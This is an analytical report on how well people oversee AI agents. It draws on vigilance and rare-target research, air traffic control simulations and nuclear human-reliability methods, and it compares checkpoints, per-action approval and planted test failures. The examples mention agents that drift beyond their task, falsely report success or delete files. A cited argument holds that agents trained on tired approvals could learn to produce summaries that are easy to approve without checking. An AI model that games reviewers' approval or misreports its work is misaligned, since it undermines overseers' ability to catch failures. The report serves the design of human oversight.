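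The problem seems worse for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity mainly makes people demand more evidence before they report a target. In their meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, people became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. They found no reliable difference between professionals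 and novices.

Becoming stricter can be reasonable. In signal detection theory, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[k(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where p is the share of failures and k is the cost of a false alarm relative to the cost of a miss. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2.12 and treats both mistakes as equally bad, so that k is 1. If half the actions are failures, her best criterion is zero and she catches 86 per cent of them. If one action in 100 is a failure, as in the storage job, her best criterion is 2.16 and she catches only about one failure in seven. She makes about nine mistakes in 1,000 actions, nearly all of them misses. With a criterion of zero she would catch 86 per cent again, but raise 143 false alarms. This would be the better policy if a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm, as it easily might for the invoices.

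Checkpoints don't remove this problem. If the engineer has to approve only permanent deletions, and 499 out of 500 are harmless, failures are rarer among her prompts than in the whole job. She may still approve the bad one, even though she hasn't had to keep watch for long. The same is true when she reviews finished work from an agent that almost always does well. Checkpoints help when failures make up a larger share of what she reviews than of the whole job. In the earlier example, 20 checks covered 360 actions and four failures, a rate of 1.1 per cent, barely above the 1 per cent for the whole job. A rule that sent her 40 suspicious actions containing the same four failures would raise the rate to 10 per cent.

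### Automation complacency

People may also check a machine less because it usually works. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this tendency, known as automation complacency, in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Sometimes the system failed to deal with a fault, and the participant had to notice. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

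Participants using automation with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, however, both groups detected failures well. Complacency thus depended on other tasks competing for attention as well as on how the automation behaved.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reported the same dependence on competing tasks across a wider range of studies. They found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They linked complacency to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of looking for other evidence, and argued that attention is central to both.

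Complacency is a particular danger when an engineer watches an agent in one window and answers email in another. Even if the agent fails no more often than before, each success gives her a reason to spend more time on the email. A checkpoint that stops the agent so she can give its plan her full attention offers some protection, but if other work is waiting, she still has an incentive to glance at the plan and approve it.

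### Are laboratory watches too dull?

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement comes largely from how the experiments are set up. Participants watch a dull display because they were told to, and nothing happens if they miss a target. Reviewing a coding agent's work is usually more interesting, and the reviewer may want to know whether it succeeds.

Some evidence supports his view. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading, a high-stakes task, in which sensitivity did not decline over time. The National Academies chapter reports experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed many targets throughout. The recent findings on motivation also suggest that a tedious experiment could exaggerate the decline.

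But Mackworth was trying to explain a failure that had already occurred in real aircraft. Researchers have since found declines in realistic studies of automated driving, where a missed event could be dangerous, and in surveillance and military monitoring. These jobs differ from supervising a coding agent, so the findings can't be used to estimate how many failures an engineer will miss after an hour, but they suggest that a decline is a real risk outside the laboratory. The objection is weaker against the effect of rarity, since the Boston radiologists were doing their normal jobs.

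### Breaks, rotation and planted failures

Breaks are the simplest remedy for a long watch. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which detection fell and responses slowed much less when observers had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. For an engineer who spends 2.8 hours approving actions, such breaks would add about 17 minutes to the job. If two people instead alternate every half-hour, each gets the half-hour rest that worked in Mackworth's experiment. Rotation needn't take more attention in total if the person off watch does other useful work, though each handover takes time. Telling observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

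Mackworth also found that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. But feedback can make the effect of rarity worse. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people became even less willing to report rare targets when they were told after every image whether they had been right. Nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to report, so people learn how rare the targets are.

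Few methods of helping people notice rare targets have worked. Showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at didn't help, and neither did filming them or making them wait before answering. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tested improved detection. That method was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

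Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they found it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. The method is mainly used for training and monitoring, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

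In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. Half the students had another 50 displays scattered among these, all with a T and all followed by feedback. The other half had a single burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. With both methods, students found significantly more of the Ts in the original displays than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. They also searched about 8 per cent longer before deciding there was no T. Later experiments suggested that extra targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback.

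A company could do the same with an agent by planting bad commands among its permission prompts and blocking them from running. At the experiment's ratio of one planted prompt for every five real ones, the engineer would spend a fifth more time reading prompts. To catch as many real failures per hour of reading, she would have to raise her catch rate by a fifth, for example from 14 per cent to about 17. The company could also use the planted failures to estimate her catch rate, which is otherwise hard to know because nobody has a list of the failures she missed. The estimate will be too high if the planted failures are easier to spot than the real ones.

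Planting test cases is not always better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the same images. The benefit also depends on what a company plants. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planted targets helped them more with whichever letter was planted more often. Planted deletions would probably make the engineer better at noticing bad deletions but do little to help her notice drift or a false report, neither of which fits easily into a single prompt.

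## What happens to air traffic controllers who monitor instead of control?

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft a safe distance apart, usually at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. She is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, and follows its traffic on a radar display. When two aircraft are on course to come too close, which controllers call a conflict, she tells one of the pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Because she gave many of the instructions herself, she knows what each aircraft is about to do. This helps her spot conflicts, whereas a person watching an AI agent has to spot failures without that help.

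In the 1990s, American airlines also wanted to shift much of the work of directing aircraft from controllers to pilots. Under a plan called free flight, pilots would choose their own routes and speeds and use satellite navigation and cockpit displays to stay clear of one another. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) cites an estimate that this would save 6 per cent of fuel. It also describes three levels of authority that controllers might keep. They could watch and intervene only in dangerous situations, veto manoeuvres that pilots announced, or approve each request in advance, as they already did. The first resembles watching an AI agent live, and the last resembles approving each of its actions.

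### Watching traffic that others direct

In a paper published in 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman directly compared the two roles by having 18 controllers handle simulated free-flight traffic. As active controllers, the participants looked for conflicts and gave instructions to prevent them. As passive monitors, they only clicked a button when they saw a conflict. Everyone did both jobs in moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and heavy traffic, averaging 17. The detailed results are in *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of notes on the paper that lists 14 controllers instead of 18.

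Controllers noticed conflicts later when they monitored traffic than when they directed it, although they did not miss significantly more of them. On average, they flagged a conflict 197 seconds in advance when monitoring and 251 seconds in advance when directing. The delay occurred only in heavy traffic, where monitors were almost two minutes slower. Monitors also remembered the altitudes of fewer aircraft (6 per cent against 17 per cent), but this difference was only marginally significant. Workload was about the same in both roles, perhaps because directing the traffic made it easier to monitor but added the work of resolving conflicts.

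The amount of traffic had a much larger effect on misses. Controllers missed 15 per cent of conflicts in moderate traffic and 65 per cent in heavy traffic. An engineer who can follow one agent well might therefore miss most of the failures when she watches several, however she supervises them. The controllers were new to traffic without fixed routes, so experience might have reduced both the misses and the delay.

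The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, used a simulation to measure what controllers knew about traffic they were only monitoring. *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) describes the test of 16 fully qualified controllers from 12 control centres. They controlled traffic as usual in some 30-minute sessions and watched recorded traffic directed by an expert in others. During each session, the researchers phoned them with questions such as which of two aircraft was higher. The answers were on the display, so the time a controller took to reply showed how well she was keeping up. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for this understanding of what is happening and what will happen next.

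Controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present when monitoring busy traffic as they did in any other condition. Their response times for questions about the future showed no such difference. After each session, controllers also matched labels to the aircraft on the screen, and they got more right when they had been directing the traffic. Yet they rated their own awareness no lower after monitoring. Willems and Truitt warn that controllers who monitor may wrongly believe they know what is going on.

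The experiment did not compare how many conflicts people missed in each role. The monitors also had vague instructions and could not affect the recorded traffic, so they had less reason to plan ahead than a supervisor who can press a stop button. The experiment is still good evidence that an engineer's confidence in her own oversight is a poor measure of its quality.

An earlier FAA simulation varied how much say the controller had. In *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997), ten controllers worked under four sets of rules:

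| Rules | What pilots had to do before changing course |
|---|---|
| Existing system, with fixed routes | Get permission |
| Direct routes | Get permission |
| Direct routes with notice | Tell the controller |
| Direct routes without notice | Nothing |

Observers rated the controllers' performance significantly lower in the two conditions where pilots didn't need permission than under the existing system. Controllers noticed no difference in their own performance. When pilots had more freedom, controllers knew less about where aircraft were, where they were going next and whether they were following instructions. Aircraft came too close together seven times when pilots gave no notice, compared with six times in the other three conditions combined, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

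These results suggest that asking for permission keeps a supervisor better informed than announcing an action. One possible reason, according to the National Research Council, is that people remember changes they make better than changes they only observe, and having to consider and approve a change may also help them remember it. If so, per-action approval has an advantage over live watching, but only if the engineer actually considers each request.

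Monitoring lowered controllers' workload in Willems and Truitt's simulation, left it about the same in Metzger and Parasuraman's, and raised it on two of three measures in the 1997 simulation by Endsley and colleagues. This is probably because the controllers had different jobs. Watching a recording is easy, but the controllers in the 1997 study still had to keep aircraft apart after losing much of their ability to predict the aircraft's movements. An engineer who is responsible for an agent's mistakes is in a similar position, so she may not find live watching restful.

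### Being called in only for decisions

In all these experiments the controllers watched continuously. In 2015, NASA researchers tried something closer to checkpoint oversight with eight retired controllers. In one condition, the radar display showed no traffic until software predicted a conflict. Every aircraft then appeared, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and the controller decided what to do. The display went blank again once no conflicts remained. In the other condition, controllers watched the traffic, found conflicts themselves and pressed a key for each one.

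*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) combined sessions of 20 and 60 minutes. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues) then looked at only the 60-minute sessions.

| | Software finds conflicts | Controller finds conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction within 30 seconds, all sessions | 49% | 59% |
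| Instruction within 30 seconds, 60-minute sessions | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to an instruction, 60-minute sessions | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Workload in normal traffic, from 1 to 6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Workload with 20% more traffic | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Time to answer an awareness question correctly | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

The first comparison suggests that people respond more slowly when software alerts them, because they have to work out the situation first. In the longer sessions, that disadvantage almost disappeared. Controllers who had been watching took longer to respond on average, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Mercer and colleagues suggest that an hour of finding conflicts by hand may have tired them. Controllers who relied on the software reported less work, answered about as many awareness questions correctly, and took only a second longer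 to answer each.

The timings are not exactly comparable. Software started the clock in one condition, but in the other the controller started it by pressing a key, perhaps after already studying the two aircraft. Some controllers also deliberately delayed an instruction to fit it into a larger plan. On the other hand, controllers whose display had just lit up sometimes had to separate overlapping labels before they could read it.

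Screen recordings showed that controllers who had been watching fitted each instruction into a plan for the whole sector, while those whom the software called in tended to fix the conflict in front of them, often with a simpler instruction such as a change of altitude. The display encouraged this because, after a controller turned an aircraft to avoid a conflict, the screen could go dark before she had put the aircraft back on course, unless she switched the display on by hand.

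This is encouraging for the use of checkpoints to catch single bad actions. An engineer who gets a prompt about deleting the invoices can probably judge it without having watched the previous 600 commands. She is more likely to make a mistake when the agent asks to rename a finance folder, because she may correct the name and approve without asking why the agent is in the finance folders at all. A prompt that lists the agent's recent changes beside the original request would make it easier for her to notice that the agent may have strayed from the task.

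The NASA experiment tested how controllers handled the conflicts that the software found, but not what happened when the software missed one. This omission is serious because controllers with a blank display would not normally have seen a missed conflict.

### When the alerts are imperfect

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports a later pair of experiments on this problem. Experienced controllers worked in simulated free flight with software that helped them detect conflicts. When the software was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it was inaccurate, controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

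The comparison shows why an average can mislead, since alerts could raise the total number of failures caught and still make people worse at catching the ones the alerts miss. Suppose software flags eight of the ten failures in the storage job and the engineer stops all eight. She would have caught one of the other two by reading the log herself, but she now reads only what the software flags and misses both. That is a good exchange unless the failure she would have caught is the one involving the invoices. Software can also raise false alarms, which waste her attention and may lead her to ignore the software.

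People may also find it harder to take over after a failure if the software has been doing more of the work. General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with one of four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had worked with more of it were less able to detect collisions. The participants had learned only a simple version of the job, so the result may not fully apply to professionals, but it agrees with the findings from experienced controllers.

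### The out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers call this difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) divides it into failing to detect a problem and failing to understand it, either of which makes a solution harder to find. The paper links both to the vigilance decrement, but a person can be alert and still be out of the loop because she doesn't know what the system has been doing.

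Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which software gave varying amounts of help. When the software failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions by themselves, and this slowness was associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the lost awareness mainly to the change from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. The amount of control people kept affected how much awareness they lost.

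In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also lowered situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when a system went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do.

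That boundary helps explain the mild results from NASA, where software pointed out conflicts but the controller still chose every instruction. An AI agent is well past the boundary because it both chooses and carries out actions. Software that only draws attention to suspicious steps is on the safer side. The National Research Council recommended a similar limit for air traffic control. It said automation should only suggest what to do when decisions are uncertain and risky, but could do more in low-risk routine work, such as passing an aircraft to the next sector.

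Lost awareness is usually temporary, since a controller who takes over can study the display until she understands it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower loss, that of skill, in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, especially since something has already gone wrong, but the operator's skill fades because the machine now does the work that maintained it. Bainbridge also observed that operators of newly automated plants still had the skills they had learned from manual control, which the next generation would lack. The most reliable systems could need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

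An engineer who has reorganised storage systems herself may recognise a risky permission change at once. Someone who joined the company after agents took over this work may not, whether she reads every command or only the final report. Approving each action exposes her to more of the commands, but she still doesn't decide which ones to use.

### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents and goes further, claiming that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight needs. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its evidence comes from research on older automation, studies of people using generative AI, interviews with developers, and users' own accounts of their work.

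Some of the evidence is directly about agents. Users describe approval fatigue, in which they stop paying close attention to the prompts they approve. Experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This supports the claim that people often oversee agents poorly, but it doesn't show that they used to do it well or that months of oversight made them worse.

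As evidence of lasting damage, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on studies of people who used AI for their own work. These report fading skills and less critical thinking, and an early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI is different from checking an agent, and brain connectivity during a task doesn't measure whether someone can catch an error. A stronger study would follow engineers for several months, with some overseeing agents and others doing the work themselves, and test both groups on the same planted failures at the beginning and end.

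Whether checkpoints would help also depends on what causes the loss. Engineers who lose skill because they no longer do the work won't regain it by spending fewer hours on oversight. But if approving hundreds of prompts teaches them to click without thinking, checkpoints could help by giving them fewer prompts. The paper's slogan, that oversight degrades the overseer, covers both possibilities, but the evidence for fading skills mostly fits the first.

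The paper's most original argument is about training, where developers often use people's approvals as a signal of success. A tired supervisor may approve a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it. A model trained on such approvals could learn to write more summaries like that, which would be even easier to approve without thought. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a potential risk and do not show that it has happened.

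They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow as a plan unfolds. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to settle into good habits. This is a reason to doubt that people will adapt easily, but it is not evidence that they will fail to adapt.

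Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to assess agents while they run, not just review their outputs, but many of their remedies involve looking less often. They suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all its changes together, and asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement. They also propose rotating people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. An engineer who spends ten hours a week overseeing agents and another hour practising without AI would need to catch a tenth more failures to keep the same yield, although the practice would also get some work done.

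### How far agents resemble aircraft

Aircraft usually leave people more time to act than AI agents do. The National Research Council expected controllers and pilots under free flight to have from a minute or two to half an hour to deal with a conflict. The storage agent takes an action every five seconds. If the engineer took an extra 118 seconds to notice drift, as monitors did to notice conflicts in heavy traffic, the agent would take another 23 actions before she stopped it. Live watching is therefore likely to work worse for agents than for aircraft.

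However, an agent, unlike an aircraft in mid-air, can usually stop while a person works out what is happening. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes systems in which a person can review and steer the agent's actions throughout a task. If the agent waits, an engineer who has been out of the loop needs time to catch up, but she doesn't have to lose the invoices.

That time still counts towards yield. In the earlier example, 20 checks of three minutes each caught 2.4 failures an hour. If the engineer needed an extra minute at each check to remember what the agent was doing, the yield would fall to 1.8. She would need about 11 extra minutes per check before the yield fell to that of per-action approval. Slow recovery is therefore a modest argument against checkpoints when the agent can pause, and a much stronger one when it has to keep going, for instance while managing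 a live service.

Controllers also have advantages that most people overseeing agents lack. Those in the study by Willems and Truitt had been fully qualified for nine years on average, and they still lost awareness without noticing. The failure they were looking for was well defined. Software can calculate whether two aircraft will come within five miles of each other, but there is no such formula for when a tidy-up has gone beyond what the company wanted. The NASA results are probably close to the best case for oversight in which software calls a person in.

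How far out of the loop a person gets also depends on how long the agent runs alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Someone who returns every ten steps has little to catch up on. The storage agent's supervisor has much more if the agent works through most of its 1,000 actions alone, and agents can now take on much longer jobs than that.

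The National Research Council proposed that air traffic should never become so dense or complex that controllers could not keep it safe if the automation failed. A company could apply the same rule to its storage agent by making it stop before it has changed more folders than the engineer could inspect and restore.

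## How do nuclear control rooms combine watching and checking?

A nuclear control room contains far more instruments than its operators can watch at once. Someone is on duty day and night, but plants don't rely on that person to notice everything. They also schedule checks and require extra ones at steps where a mistake would be dangerous.

Alarms light up and sound when a measurement passes a set limit. Most displays have no alarm, so operators scan them at intervals for anything unusual. Staff also walk round the plant to inspect valves and other equipment. When shifts change, the outgoing crew tells the incoming one what is out of order. Some procedures contain hold points, where work has to stop until another person has inspected it. After a critical step, such as reopening a valve, a second person may verify the result.

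| Practice | When a person looks | Does the work wait? | Type of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the panels during a delicate operation | All the time | No | Continuous |
| Responding to alarms | When a measurement passes a limit | No | Checkpoint |
| Scans and walk-rounds | On a schedule | No | Checkpoint |
| Shift handover | At each change of crew | No | Checkpoint |
| Hold point | At a marked step | Yes | Checkpoint |
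| Independent verification | After a critical step | Sometimes | Checkpoint |

Most of these practices are checkpoints, even though the operators never leave the room. Their constant presence mainly lets them respond quickly when a check or an alarm reveals a problem. Constant staffing is expensive if the plant catches only a few serious failures a year, but a reactor accident would do enough harm to justify it. When an AI agent tidies a company's storage, the possible harm is seldom great enough to justify the same arrangement.

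### How often do checkers miss errors?

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make or miss errors, so that engineers can include those errors when they calculate a plant's risk. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), from a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cites an estimate that human error contributes 50 to 70 per cent of the risk at nuclear plants.

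The best-known source of such estimates is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft of a handbook that reached its final form in 1983. It gives these chances that a person checking someone else's work will miss an error:

| Type of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
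| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Second person repeating a routine check | 50% |

A catch rate of 90 per cent is far above the 14 per cent used earlier for an engineer approving every action. But Swain and Guttmann assume that the checker can see directly whether something is wrong, such as whether a valve is open when it should be closed. The engineer has to judge whether renaming a finance folder is part of the job.

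They also had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience of weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30 and 90 per cent of defects. The inspectors did worst when at most 1 per cent of items were defective, when they inspected passively, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect. All three conditions apply to per-action approval of the storage job, so 30 per cent is probably a better guide than 90.

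Estimated error rates for reading displays depend heavily on whether the operator has a specific question. Someone who checks one meter for a particular reason misreads it about once in 1,000 checks if it has clearly marked limits, and three times in 1,000 if it has none. Swain and Guttmann consider a general scan of the panels for abnormal readings much less reliable, though they based their model of scanning largely on judgement. An engineer at a checkpoint will therefore probably do better answering "Does this folder have a backup?" than looking through a log for anything that seems wrong.

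The miss rate also depends on how inspectors use the checklist. On a walk-round, an inspector who ticks off each item while looking at it misses about 1 per cent of the items in the wrong state. One who looks at several items and then ticks them all misses about 10 per cent. Swain and Guttmann assume that half of inspectors use the list properly, which gives an average miss rate of 5.5 per cent. Some reviewers of the handbook thought this assumption too optimistic.

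In their model of walk-rounds, an inspector also becomes less likely to notice the same fault on each successive day. Someone who has walked past a fault several times may have come to see it as normal. The earlier formula for a fallible reviewer does not account for this, so it may overstate the chance that a reviewer who keeps returning to the same agent will notice a fault.

Supervisors are even less likely to discover that someone has not done a job at all. If a worker forgets a spoken instruction to reopen a valve, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90 per cent chance that the supervisor will go on believing it is open. Workers forget only about one such instruction in 1,000, so supervisors seldom check. An agent's false report of success creates the same problem, and supervisors are less likely to check an agent with a good record.

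Sometimes an inspector approves work without really checking it. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a part should be fastened, then watch over the assembler's shoulder as he tightened it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the correct figure. The assembler looked at the inspector rather than the meter while tightening the part, and the inspector approved it. A risk analyst would have assumed that this check caught 90 per cent of errors, but it caught none. An engineer who judges an AI agent's work by reading the agent's own summary makes the same mistake.

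### Why does a second signature add so little?

Suppose workers leave 1,000 valves in the wrong position. A checker with a checklist misses 10 per cent of these errors, so she finds 900. If a second checker is equally good, and his misses have nothing to do with hers, he finds 90 of the remaining 100. Ten errors, or 1 per cent, get past both.

In practice, the second checker expects to find nothing because a colleague has already signed. The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Human reliability analysts allow for this with a degree of dependence, d, which runs from 0 to 1. If k is the second checker's chance of missing an error when the checks are independent, his chance of missing one that she missed is

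d + (1 − d)k

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that this formula covers all five levels of dependence in the handbook. (THERP is the handbook's method.) With k at 10 per cent, the levels give these results:

| Dependence | d | Second checker misses | Errors he finds, out of 100 | Errors that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
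| Zero | 0 | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| Low | 5% | 14.5% | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 23% | 77 | 23 |
| High | 50% | 55% | 45 | 55 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100 |

Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between successive checkers, so 55 errors get through instead of the ten expected if the checkers were independent. They give no credit for a third checker on a routine task.

The first checker finds 900 errors and the second finds 45. If both take the same time, the second finds only a twentieth as many per hour, and even if the two checks were fully independent, that would rise only to a tenth. A second approval is therefore best reserved for irreversible actions such as permanent deletions.

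A second signature can also make the first checker less careful. Swain and Guttmann reject a similar worry, that workers become careless when they know someone will check their work, because a worker would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel out a checker who catches 90 per cent of them. A dependent second checker gives much less protection. If the first checker's miss rate rose from 10 per cent to just over 18 because she was relying on the second checker, his signature would provide no benefit.

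An experiment at an electronics plant supports the idea that repeated checks bring diminishing returns. The first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects, and each of the next two found about 15 per cent more. Together they found 75 per cent, whereas three independent inspections as good as the first would have found 83 per cent. The inspectors knew it was an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected later checks at a real plant to be less effective.

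Hospitals have had trouble keeping double checks independent. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) describes research by Westbrook and colleagues on nurses who had to double-check certain medicines. The nurses complied more than 90 per cent of the time, but the two checks were independent in only 1 per cent of administrations. Where double-checking was compulsory, the researchers found no significant association between it and medication errors.

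People can make a second check more useful by changing how they do it. The course by Kelly and Boring covers SPAR-H, a later method that grades the dependence between one human failure and the next. Dependence is complete when the same crew acts at about the same time and place, but low when a different crew acts later. Swain and Guttmann suggest that two people can count as independent if they read a display separately and record it on separate sheets. For a risky deletion, the second engineer should therefore open the folder and decide before seeing what the first engineer said.

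### Do later data support these estimates?

For four decades, analysts used the handbook's dependence equations unchanged, although the values had no documented basis. Yang and Park tried to estimate the values from experiments in which students operated a simplified simulator. For pairs of actions during a reactor start-up, they calculated how much more likely a student was to fail the second action after failing the first. The degree of dependence ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent across eight pairs.

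This range includes the 50 per cent that Swain and Guttmann assume for successive checkers, but it supports that figure only weakly. Each estimate came from 12 to 16 students, of whom only one or two failed both actions. Every listed pair of actions had at least one double failure, so the results may overstate dependence in general. They also measure dependence between one person's successive actions, not between a worker and a checker. Professional operators made too few errors on the simulator to provide a better test.

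The NRC has since compiled a larger dataset on human error and used it to develop a newer method. The older figures are still useful for comparing ways of checking, such as hands-on and passive checks.

### The alarms at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators didn't realise what was happening. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

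More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the President's Commission found that operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. The danger of having too many alarms had come up during the plant's design, but nobody resolved it.

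The alarms had already lost some of their value in ordinary operation. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. An operator who sees dozens of warnings every day can't stop to investigate each one. The President's Commission concluded that the control room might be adequate for normal running but was "seriously deficient under accident conditions". A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent if it tested its oversight only on days when little went wrong.

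Swain and Guttmann note that staff were still making wrong diagnoses more than two hours into the accident, even though several colleagues had joined them. They quote Thomas Sheridan's warning that members of a team can reinforce one another's misunderstandings, which is another form of dependence, and become less reliable than one person thinking carefully.

Written procedures did not solve the problem either. A study cited in the handbook judged only seven of 15 relevant procedures adequate. The procedure for a loss of coolant didn't tell operators what to do if the emergency injection system had already started automatically.

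After the accident, regulators paid more attention to the people who run plants. NRC's *Human Factors Issues* describes a programme covering staffing, training, licensing examinations, procedures, management, the design of controls and displays, and human reliability. In 1981 the agency published guidelines for reviewing control rooms, which plant owners used to look for faults in their own. In 1983 it published a report on alarms, *Near-Term Improvements for Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Annunciator Systems* (Rankin, Duvernay and colleagues).

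Swain and Guttmann estimated that better design would make errors with displays and controls 2 to 10 times less likely, and that correcting common faults in procedures would make the related errors 3 to 10 times less likely. Even a twofold improvement would roughly match what the second signature achieved in the valve example, without taking another person's time at every check. For agents, this is a reason to improve what the engineer sees at a checkpoint before adding another approver.

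### Do operators lose track when automation does more?

The combined analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that people's situation awareness, or knowledge of what is happening, tends to fall as automation does more. Researchers later tested this with licensed operating crews in a simulator that reproduces a complete control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation, but their situation awareness rose as the automation did more.

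Another simulation of a nuclear plant compared automatic with semi-automatic operation. The automatic mode made the work less mentally demanding, and situation awareness was similar in both modes, but participants found the automatic mode frustrating.

These results show that the out-of-the-loop problem is not inevitable. The licensed crews were following procedures, so they may have found it easy to predict what the automation should do next. An engineer has less basis for such predictions when an AI agent chooses its own steps. Her situation might be more like the crews' if the agent followed a detailed plan she had approved and software flagged each departure from it.

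The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, has run four simulator studies of operators working with highly automated systems. A review of the studies recommends giving priority to whether operators can recover from unforeseen events, since procedures alone can't guide them through such events. Halden researchers have also described scenarios in which automation keeps pursuing its goals without information about a fault in the plant. A similar case would be a storage agent that kept deleting original files after a backup had silently failed.

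### What can people who oversee agents borrow?

Three things help people in control rooms diagnose a problem: engineers know many of the ways a plant can fail, operators have written procedures, and many faults develop slowly. SPAR-H gives a rough idea of how much each one helps. It starts with a 1 per cent chance of a wrong diagnosis and multiplies this by a factor for each condition.

| Condition | Favourable | Unfavourable |
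|---|---|---|
| Type of problem | Obvious: × 0.1 | Highly complex: × 5 |
| Procedure | Based on symptoms: × 0.5 | None: × 50 |
| Time | Over half an hour, and over twice what is normally needed: × 0.01 | Barely enough: × 10 |

Most agent tasks lack the first two advantages. Nobody has a full list of the ways a tidy-up can go wrong, and there is rarely a procedure for deciding whether one has gone too far. When there is no procedure and everything else is normal, the chance of a wrong diagnosis rises from 1 to 50 per cent. A company that runs the same job every month could partly fix this by writing down which changes are normal and what the engineer should do about the others.

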